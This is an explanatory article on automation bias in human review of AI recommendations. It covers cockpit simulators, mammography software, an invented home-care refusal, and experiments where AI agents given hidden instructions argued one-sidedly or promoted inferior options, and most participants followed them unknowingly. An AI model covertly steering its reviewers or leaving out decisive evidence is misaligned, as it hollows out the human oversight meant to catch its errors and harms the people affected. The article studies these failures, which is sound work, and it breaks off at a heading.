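# Automation bias in human review of AI recommendations that look reasonable and well supported

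## What automation bias is and how over-reliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s while studying pilots in simulated cockpits. It now comes up wherever a computer proposes a decision and a person has to approve it. For example, radiologists read scans that software has already marked, judges see a computed risk score before they rule, and moderators review posts that an AI has labelled hateful. These people are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, but how many they catch depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Mistakes supported by plausible reasons are among the hardest to catch.

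In an invented case, a woman of 79 asks her council for help at home with washing and dressing. The council's AI assistant recommends refusal. It cites the policy clause that reserves home care for people who cannot wash or dress unaided, along with three documents: an occupational therapist's assessment from the spring, a summary from her family doctor, and her application form, on which she wrote that she manages most days. The assistant leaves out an eleven-day-old letter in her file from a hospital that treated her after a fall. In the letter, the hospital doctor writes that she can no longer dress without help.

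The council officer who has to approve the refusal conscientiously checks everything on the screen and finds no errors, but the refusal is wrong. The clause exists and applies to requests of this kind. The therapist did find, in the spring, that the applicant could wash and dress alone. The family doctor mentions no difficulty, and the form contains the sentence about managing.

An officer who checks each stated reason against the file can find out whether the reasons are true, but no number of such checks will uncover a document that none of the reasons mentions. To find the letter, the officer has to start from the file, or from a general idea of what such a file should contain, then compare it with the recommendation and ask what is missing. This increases the time and effort needed to find out whether a recommendation is sound, and the officer cannot know beforehand whether there is anything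 to find. An incomplete recommendation is one whose stated reasons are true and comply with the rules but which omits a fact or option that could change the decision, even if it turns out not to. If the hospital had found the applicant unhurt, the refusal would have stood, but the officer would have needed the letter to know that.

By approving the refusal, the officer makes two errors that researchers usually treat separately. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, defines an omission error as missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite signs that contradict it. The two are easy to tell apart with a simple alarm, because a false alarm can lead to commission errors and an alarm that fails to sound can lead to omission errors. With an incomplete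 recommendation, one error leads to the other. The officer overlooks the letter because nothing on the screen pointed to it, and so follows a wrong recommendation.

Automation complacency is a related problem in which people check a system less because it is usually right. An officer who has searched the full file two hundred times and never found anything missing will, understandably, search it less often. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving "from decision-maker to AI reviewer" and warns that when an AI rarely errs, they may become less vigilant and miss the errors it does make.

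### Two rates

Researchers cannot measure a tendency directly, so they count reviewers' decisions. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer accepts, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer rejects. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. Trust does not reliably predict whether someone will rely on a system, because the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects that choice.

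In another invented example, an AI makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and three reviewers each assess all of them. An override is any decision that differs from the recommendation.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Overrides | 0 | 10 | 10 |
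| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 90 | 96 | 82 |

An auditor who looked only at agreement, or only at the number of overrides, could not tell B from C. But eight of B's ten overrides are right, while C's ten are no better than a random selection, and C ends up with worse decisions than A, who approved everything unread. Any competent reviewer will mostly agree with a system that is right nine times in ten, so agreement is not a fault in itself. B agrees with the AI 90 times and is right to do so in 88 of them.

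Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well on agreement while merely complying with it. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of decision. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their results may not apply to professional reviewers.

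A stricter measure counts over-reliance only when someone switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this measure, comparing each person's answers before and after the advice. An officer who would have refused the home-care request without any AI has made a mistake, but this measure doesn't count it as over-reliance. The measure requires a decide-first procedure, in which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. If the file and recommendation arrive together, there is no first answer to compare, so the measure misses officers who never formed a view of their own.

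If over-reliance means only giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, under-reliance can be the larger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from AI systems made that mistake 1.7% of the time and missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct help. But over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

All these figures can be calculated only by someone who knows which recommendations were wrong. Researchers know this in an experiment, but nobody in an office does unless someone mixes planted errors, meaning recommendations known to be flawed, in with the real ones. Language model output is harder still to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, it can be partly correct. The home-care refusal, for example, combines true statements with a wrong conclusion, so a study that scored each statement separately would rate it as accurate.

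### From control rooms to AI

This worry predates current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic systems had taken over the controls and left operators to monitor them. It cites vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log helped little, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

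The other part concerns competence. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow the computation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to do the job, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when checking the result. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." That is too strong for the council officer, who can open the file and study it for an hour if her caseload allows. It fits better where the AI weighs more evidence than any reviewer could read.

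Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues named automation bias and showed both omission and commission errors in flight simulations. Researchers long treated complacency separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined the two in one model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If that is right, an officer with sixty requests will check each one less thoroughly than an officer with only one, however careful both are.

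Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to terms like "complacency" and "over-reliance" because they imply that the reviewer is at fault, which leads organisations to turn to training when the cause may lie in the tool. Their evidence came from clinicians reading mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by other readers on other cases, and the harmful effects could appear even where readers reported mistrusting it. False prompts may be one cause. A more sensitive tool usually produces more of them, and the time a reader spends dismissing them leaves less for searching the rest of the image, so the reader can miss a cancer without having deferred to the software. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason to use "over-reliance"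 to describe a rate without implying a cause.

People also err in the opposite direction, through algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to distrust an algorithm's decisions and prefer human ones. Research summarised in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) finds that this aversion grows after people have watched an algorithm fail, even when the algorithm outperforms humans overall. An officer who was embarrassed by the assistant's mistake last month may override a sound refusal it recommends today. A rise in overrides therefore does not prove that reviewers have started to think for themselves, because they may have gone from over-relying on the assistant (A's column in the table) to distrusting it (C's).

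### The current evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis prepared with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. It gives no general figure for the bias, whose size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. As possible remedies, it mentions giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly and deliberately.

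The experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe most fully, by Beck and colleagues, had more mixed results than their short account suggests. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand and knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect. Those who also had to enter the correct value made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, as Bengio and colleagues report, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. The extra work made people more likely to accept figures, right or wrong, without making them less accurate overall. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each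 kind of error does. For a home-care applicant, a wrongly approved refusal does far more harm than a needless second look at her file.

The kinds of error that participants caught are more directly relevant to incomplete recommendations. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage rests on very few items, and a professional who knew the rules by heart would presumably do better. Still, the pattern is consistent with the home-care case. Participants more often caught errors they could find by checking the source than errors they had to reason about, and a letter missing from the screen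 is harder to notice than either.

### Not noticing, being persuaded, and not acting

An over-reliance rate does not distinguish between people who accepted the same wrong recommendation for different reasons. Suppose three officers, Meera, Tom and Ruth, each approve the home-care refusal.

Meera does not know that the hospital letter exists, so she never considers it. Alberdi and colleagues call the corresponding failure in their readers "reduced search". The experiment by Beck and colleagues may show a trace of it. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 on tables with a right one, and they would probably have spent longer on the wrong figures if they had found them suspicious.

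Tom reads the letter but is still persuaded by the assistant. The therapist's assessment is long and detailed and the clause is clear, so he decides that the effects of the fall will pass. He had all the evidence but weighed it wrongly. Skitka tested whether people make commission errors because they fail to look for other information or because they look at it and discount it. Alberdi and colleagues describe a less visible form of over-reliance, in which reviewers with a tool come to require stronger evidence before acting without its prompt.

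Ruth reads the letter and thinks the refusal is wrong. The override form offers only two grounds, a misapplied clause and a misquoted document, and she can't honestly tick either, so she signs the letter. Doubting a recommendation without having a ground for rejecting it that the procedure accepts is called hesitation. Her review is symbolic because it formally takes place but could not have changed the outcome, whereas substantive review detects flawed recommendations at a useful rate and can change them. A screen that displayed every recent document would have helped Meera, but it would have done little for Tom and nothing for Ruth, who needs a third option on the form.

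## Failing to notice what is missing: fault trees and cockpit simulators

Meera approved the home-care refusal because she did not know that the hospital letter existed, and the list of reasons on her screen looked complete. People are poor at noticing what such a list leaves out, even in a field they know well. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (2012, a chapter first published as an article in 1978). They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into branches, to show why a car will not start. It had seven branches, including the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and a final branch for "all other problems".

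One group of participants saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree from which the researchers had cut three main branches. Removing the ignition system from a diagram does not change how often it fails, so the cases from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems". In a hypothetical example, if people who see the full tree assign 30 cases to the three branches and 10 to "all other problems", people who see the pruned tree should assign 40 to "all other problems". Someone who assigns only 15 has spread the other 25 cases over the branches still shown, and has overestimated those causes.

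Participants with the pruned tree did not fully make this correction. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same insensitivity to omissions in garage mechanics as in students. The mechanics' result is more worrying, because mechanics know that cars have ignition systems. They had a labelled place to put that knowledge, but the diagram seems to have determined which causes came to mind. A council officer who knows that hospitals write letters after falls may still not think of one while reading a tidy list of other documents. But the participants were estimating frequencies, without a computer or a recommendation to approve, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people come to depend on a machine to point things out.

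### An aid that leaves six events unannounced

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested that dependence by giving an automated aid to only half of their participants. According to Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds and then returned to normal if nobody responded.

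The aid announced these events and told the student which action to take. The eight flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and for the other six gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, so the events were easy to see for anyone looking. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing, so a missed event was one to which the student did not react at all. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

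The aid nevertheless improved total performance. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. Those with the aid got about eleven more ordinary events right and about six fewer of the events on which the aid failed. According to the published abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which it failed. A manager who compared only the totals would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would not know that students now missed things they would otherwise have seen. That trade is acceptable when the six missed items are waypoints, but may not be when they are hospital letters.

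Students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on its silence even though they underrated it, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these results. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the tasks made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered that question after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

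The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and no lives were at stake. Their task was also easier than an officer's in one respect, because the gauge that the aid ignored was on the same screen, whereas the hospital letter is in a file that the officer has to open and read. The 41% should therefore not be taken as an estimate of how often officers would miss such a letter, and the true rate could well be higher.

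### Pilots, co-pilots and accountability

Professional pilots have far more practice at monitoring instruments, and far better reasons to do it, but they also made errors in simulated flights in a study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. The pilots flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", which show flight information on electronic displays.

The best-known event in the group's pilot trials was a false fire warning. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other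 signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This suggests that an organisation cannot find out how its reviewers behave by asking them what they would do.

Asking them what they did is not much safer. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who shut down an engine because of one message could sincerely recall other signs of fire that were not there. An officer who has to justify an approval in writing might likewise record that a recent assessment supported it, when she had seen only the one from the spring. A log of the documents she opened would be better evidence than her account.

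The same study varied how accountable pilots were held and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. An employer who tells staff they are accountable is imposing the kind of demand that had no significant effect in the study, and cannot count on it to make them feel accountable.

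Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students flying in pairs were just as likely as students flying alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions, even though two people have two chances to notice a gauge. The experiment had 144 participants, of whom 48 flew alone. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. That makes it a slightly unfair test of a second reviewer, although second reviewers in offices also have other work.

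The researchers also added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the participants, but this had no effect. They varied the training as well. Some students learned only that they could check the aid, others that they had to, and others heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students who heard the explanation still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, but this was fewer than the 3.31 among those who learned that they had to check and the 3.84 among those who learned only that they could.

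Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither crew size, training nor prompts made a significant difference. The explanation had told them to watch the instruments when the aid announced nothing. These omission errors were probably harder to reduce because a wrong instruction gives students something to check at a particular moment, whereas catching an unannounced event requires them to monitor everything continuously, even though they will usually find nothing. This suggests that training, at least in the short form these students received, may not be an effective remedy for incomplete recommendations.

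### Cancers that the software did not mark

The students were novices doing an artificial task, but something similar happened to clinicians who used marking software to read real mammograms and decide which patients to recall for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the software fails to mark a cancer. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. In the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the right area in ten, only a wrong area in eleven, and nothing in nine.

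Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers suspected that the cases might just be very hard, so they gave the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| What the software had marked | Cancers recalled by readers with the software | Cancers recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| The right area (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
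| Only a wrong area (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The gap is largest for cancers the software had not marked. Six experienced readers later re-examined the films, knowing where each cancer was, and from their ratings the researchers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Even without those six, readers with the software recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

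Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers may have failed as Meera did, by ending their search early, and others as Tom did, by dismissing an ambiguous spot because it had no mark. Either mistake would be understandable. The software put about two marks on the average case, most of them on nothing important, so a case with no marks seemed probably normal. The readers had also used the software in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of the cancers, and nobody warned them that it would now miss two thirds. Only ten readers returned the final questionnaire. Of those, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful this time because fewer were distracting.

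The researchers designed the second half of the comparison only after seeing the first, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with the software may have differed from the others in some way that explains the result, although more of them were radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), which should have helped them. The set of cases is a more serious limit. Half of the women had cancer, a far higher share than in a screening clinic, and a clinic would soon stop using a tool that failed this often. The experiment shows that missing marks can lower detection, but not how many cancers clinics miss for this reason.

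The earlier trial allows a better comparison, because each of its 50 readers examined all 180 cases both with and without the software. On average, the software made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data and found opposite effects in two groups of readers. For the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases, the software raised the share of easier cancers they recalled by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered the share of difficult cancers they recalled by 14.5 points. According to the team's earlier analyses, the software had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly.

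The size of the loss is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points), because the study had only six readers and 15 difficult cancers, and the team drew the dividing lines after looking at the data. But the direction makes sense. Weaker readers gain from marks on cancers they might have overlooked, and lose little when the software fails to mark a cancer they would have missed anyway. The best readers find cancers that the software cannot, and the lack of a mark can mislead them on those cancers. If the same holds for AI recommendations, an organisation that relies on its best reviewers to catch what the AI leaves out may find that the AI makes them worse at it.

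### An answer in place of "I don't know"

A language model almost always produces an answer, whereas a cockpit aid or a mammogram program may produce no alert. The model's answer can keep people from noticing a gap in their own knowledge. An officer who reads a thin file without AI may well feel that she cannot decide yet and ask for more documents. If the file comes with a fluent recommendation, she may never feel that way.

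Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details too minor to be discussed much online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

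In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, which ruled out technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. Participants chose whether to ask the AI in experiments 2 and 3, but its answer appeared automatically in experiment 4.

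| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

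When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers across the three experiments fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have lowered that share, so some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Participants with the AI were also more confident in experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence. With no money at stake, their average rating was 76 out of 100, compared with about 30 for those without the AI.

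Putting money at stake helped only a little. Participants who could lose money asked the AI less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3, and gave more correct answers. In experiment 4 they could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, but their share of correct answers still doubled from 7% to 14%, which means they overrode the AI more often. In experiments 3 and 4 they also declined more often than participants who had the AI but no money at stake, though in experiment 2 the difference was negligible. The researchers had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this in any experiment.

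In experiment 3, participants with the AI and money at stake still answered 76% of the questions wrong, while answering 16% correctly and declining 8%. Each correct answer earned ten cents and each wrong answer lost ten, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Declining all six would have cost them nothing. Participants without the AI lost about three cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues compare the effect of money with an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which making people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance and commission errors. But the accountability demands placed on the pilots had no measurable effect. The tests differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. Perhaps a definite penalty for each wrong answer makes people doubt that answer, while general accountability gives them no reason to doubt any particular one.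 Few office reviewers face anything like a penalty per error, because few of their errors are ever discovered.

The researchers argue that, because the AI was nearly always wrong, relying on it cannot have been sensible delegation. This is only partly convincing, because the participants did not know that the questions were rigged. When the researchers put the same questions to leading models, including GPT-5.5, all failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected a useful answer and felt more confident after getting an answer. The experiments show that this expectation can do harm when it is mistaken, but they don't show that it is irrational.

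The experiments also leave out the situation of most reviewers, whose AI is usually right. Participants never received good advice, and no one has tested whether a reliable AI reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. The subject matter was trivial, the sums were small, and the researchers did not record whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked the question up elsewhere. Still, participants could decline to answer without penalty, with a single click or by leaving a blank, and hardly any did. Postponing the home-care decision takes more effort, because the officer has to write to a hospital and explain the delay.

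## Expert analysts and an AI agent that argued honestly for one side

Many recommendations concern questions with no single right answer. Suppose the hospital letter in the home-care case had stated that the applicant can still dress alone on good days, slowly and in pain. Two careful officers could then read the policy clause differently and disagree about whether she can dress "unaided". An assistant that argues well for one reading has made no mistake, so an officer who looks for mistakes will find none. But if it favours the same reading in every file, the council has in effect adopted a policy that nobody there chose.

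In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested how far experts follow an AI on decisions of this kind. They did the research at Anthropic, which makes the AI. Their 50 participants practised causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what a programme or treatment changed. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, and then made a policy recommendation.

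### Five decisions about one farm programme

The client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for members who chose to enrol. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, each participant acted as lead analyst, estimated how much the service raised productivity, gave a confidence interval, and advised whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The board had set a threshold gain of about 3–4%.

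Participants had to make five decisions along the way, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the researchers' diagram of these decisions.

| Decision | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | Whether extra spending counts against the service |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | How the analysis allows for enrolled farms having been different from the start |
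| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Whether the estimate describes the farms that volunteered or all farms |
| Weighting | Each farm equally, or by production | How much large farms count |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | The advice to the board |

A levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled farms with that of other farms, after correcting for measured differences between them. It gives a misleading result if the enrolled farms were better run in some way that nobody measured. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over time. It gives a misleading result if the two groups were already changing at different rates.

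Such choices can move an estimate across the board's threshold, as two invented examples show. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6%, but farmers who follow its advice spend 4% more on fertiliser and labour. The gain is 6% per hectare, which clears the threshold, but only about 2% per dollar spent, which does not. Or suppose that nine small farms each gain 5%, while one large farm that grows half the crop gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if every farm counts equally and 2.5% if farms are weighted by production. All of these figures are correct. The first four decisions allow 16 combinations, so one dataset can yield 16 competent analyses, some of which support opposite advice.

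A specialist might still object that the options were not equally good, but could prefer one without being able to call the other an error. The board was thinking of extending the service to every farm, so an estimate for the full membership seems closer to its question than one for the volunteers. But there is no direct evidence of what the service would do for farms that never enrolled, so a cautious analyst could prefer the narrower estimate.

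For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent received the result in hidden instructions. The German website KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the instructions also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". Its advice was soundly reasoned but incomplete, because it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

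### What the coin flips changed

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express the result as a difference of 72 percentage points. If 86% of participants chose yield per hectare when the agent favoured it, and 14% did when the agent favoured yield per cost, the agent's position changed that share by 72 points.

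The second figure is the better measure of influence, because the 86% includes people who would have chosen the same option anyway. Unless some participants deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions, and the other 28% would have been the same either way.

On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. According to KIberblick, the researchers think many participants had no opinion yet. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgments towards it. Like Meera, some of these participants may never have noticed that there was anything to decide.

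Other analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for its own, so an early anchor cannot fully explain their decisions. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched to its option. That was 53 points more than when it agreed, which implies that only about 7% changed sides in that case. These figures probably rest on a few dozen decisions, because the agent so often spoke first, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

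The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its position moved the choice between rolling out and discontinuing by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With roughly 25 participants in each group, 17 points is about four people, so the trial was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. Participants were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but this could also have been chance (p = 0.11).

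The analysts also had less freedom in choosing the recommendation than in making the other decisions. An analyst who has estimated a gain of 6% for a board that wants 3–4% has little left to decide. That estimate followed from the four earlier choices, which the coin toss had largely determined. In an analysis not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's four assigned positions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that lets an agent do the analysis and reserves the final decision for a person may therefore leave that person little choice.

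### Measuring influence when no answer is wrong

The usual rates cannot describe this result. An over-reliance rate measures how often people accept wrong recommendations, and here none were wrong. An under-reliance rate would be even less suitable, because if every recommendation is defensible, every override counts as rejecting a sound one. The rate would penalise participants for any disagreement with the agent and give a perfect score to anyone who always agreed with it, even though a coin toss decided which side it argued.

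Herdağdelen and colleagues ask instead whether the person would have chosen differently if the AI had favoured the other option. Randomly assigning the AI's position makes it possible to answer this for a group without knowing the right answer. It cannot be answered for one person's decision, because that person sees the AI argue for only one option. An analyst who chose difference-in-differences after the agent recommended it might have chosen it anyway. The measure also does not show whether the influence did any harm.

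Fact-checking can still protect people when one option really is worse. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated options for everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisors raised the odds that participants would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, and in the financial scenarios between 79% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. One type of inferior option was a product that did not exist, which a suspicious shopper could have discovered. The farm analysts, however, could have verified every statement the agent made without getting any closer to noticing its influence.

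### Whose reasons they were

After the task, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who recalled signs of fire that were never there. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's positions were assigned, and that participants who always followed it were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

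The evidence that the analysts deceived themselves is thin. They were asked for reasons, and a good answer to "why yield per hectare?" is about yields, whoever first thought of the argument. People also repeat arguments that have convinced them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

The Transmitter describes a clearer case, an older experiment in which researchers showed estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. Their account of what had influenced them was false, whereas the farm analysts mostly left the influence out of theirs.

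For a manager reading the justification, though, there is little difference. Many organisations ask reviewers for written reasons as proof that they thought for themselves. In this trial, three quarters of the participants gave reasons that came at least partly from the system they were supposed to supervise.

Transcripts of the work may be no more revealing. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by having a model attribute each decision to the user or to the agent. It attributed to users about 70% of planning decisions, which include the choice of approach, and 20% of execution decisions. In much of this work, the planning figure may reflect real human control, since someone who wants software built usually arrives with a purpose. But if the agent proposes a statistical method and the user agrees, a reader of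 the transcript could reasonably credit the user with the decision. The farm trial suggests that many such decisions would have been different if the agent had proposed something else.

### How far the result carries over

The hidden instructions probably made the effect larger. An agent told to promote one option will argue harder for it than an agent that only prefers it, so 86% is not an estimate of how often analysts follow Claude Code in ordinary work. But the coin flip often made the agent argue for an option it would not have picked, which may have weakened its arguments.

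The team also registered its analysis plan late, when 17 of the 50 participants had already started. Researchers register a plan so that they can't adjust the analysis to suit their data. The delay matters little for the main result, because the coin flips were random regardless and no reasonable choice of analysis would produce a 72-point difference if there were no real effect. It matters more for the smaller secondary effects.

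The fictional client is a more serious limitation. A real analyst who was unsure whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar could ask the board which it cared about, or might already know from years of working with it. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and no farmer would lose a service because of their report. Analysts with local knowledge and something at stake might well resist the agent more, but they might also have other deadlines and less time to examine its argument.

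Nearly a third of the participants had no more than two years of experience in analysis, but research experience did not reliably predict who would be influenced, and neither did self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI, according to IT之家. With only 50 participants, the study could have missed a moderate protective effect of experience, and other evidence suggests that expertise does help with a different task. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who completed a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's output.

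The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people recognise invalid work, and the farm agent's proposals were valid. An expert who examined one closely would have correctly concluded that it was a reasonable way to do the analysis.

### Was it a mistake to defer?

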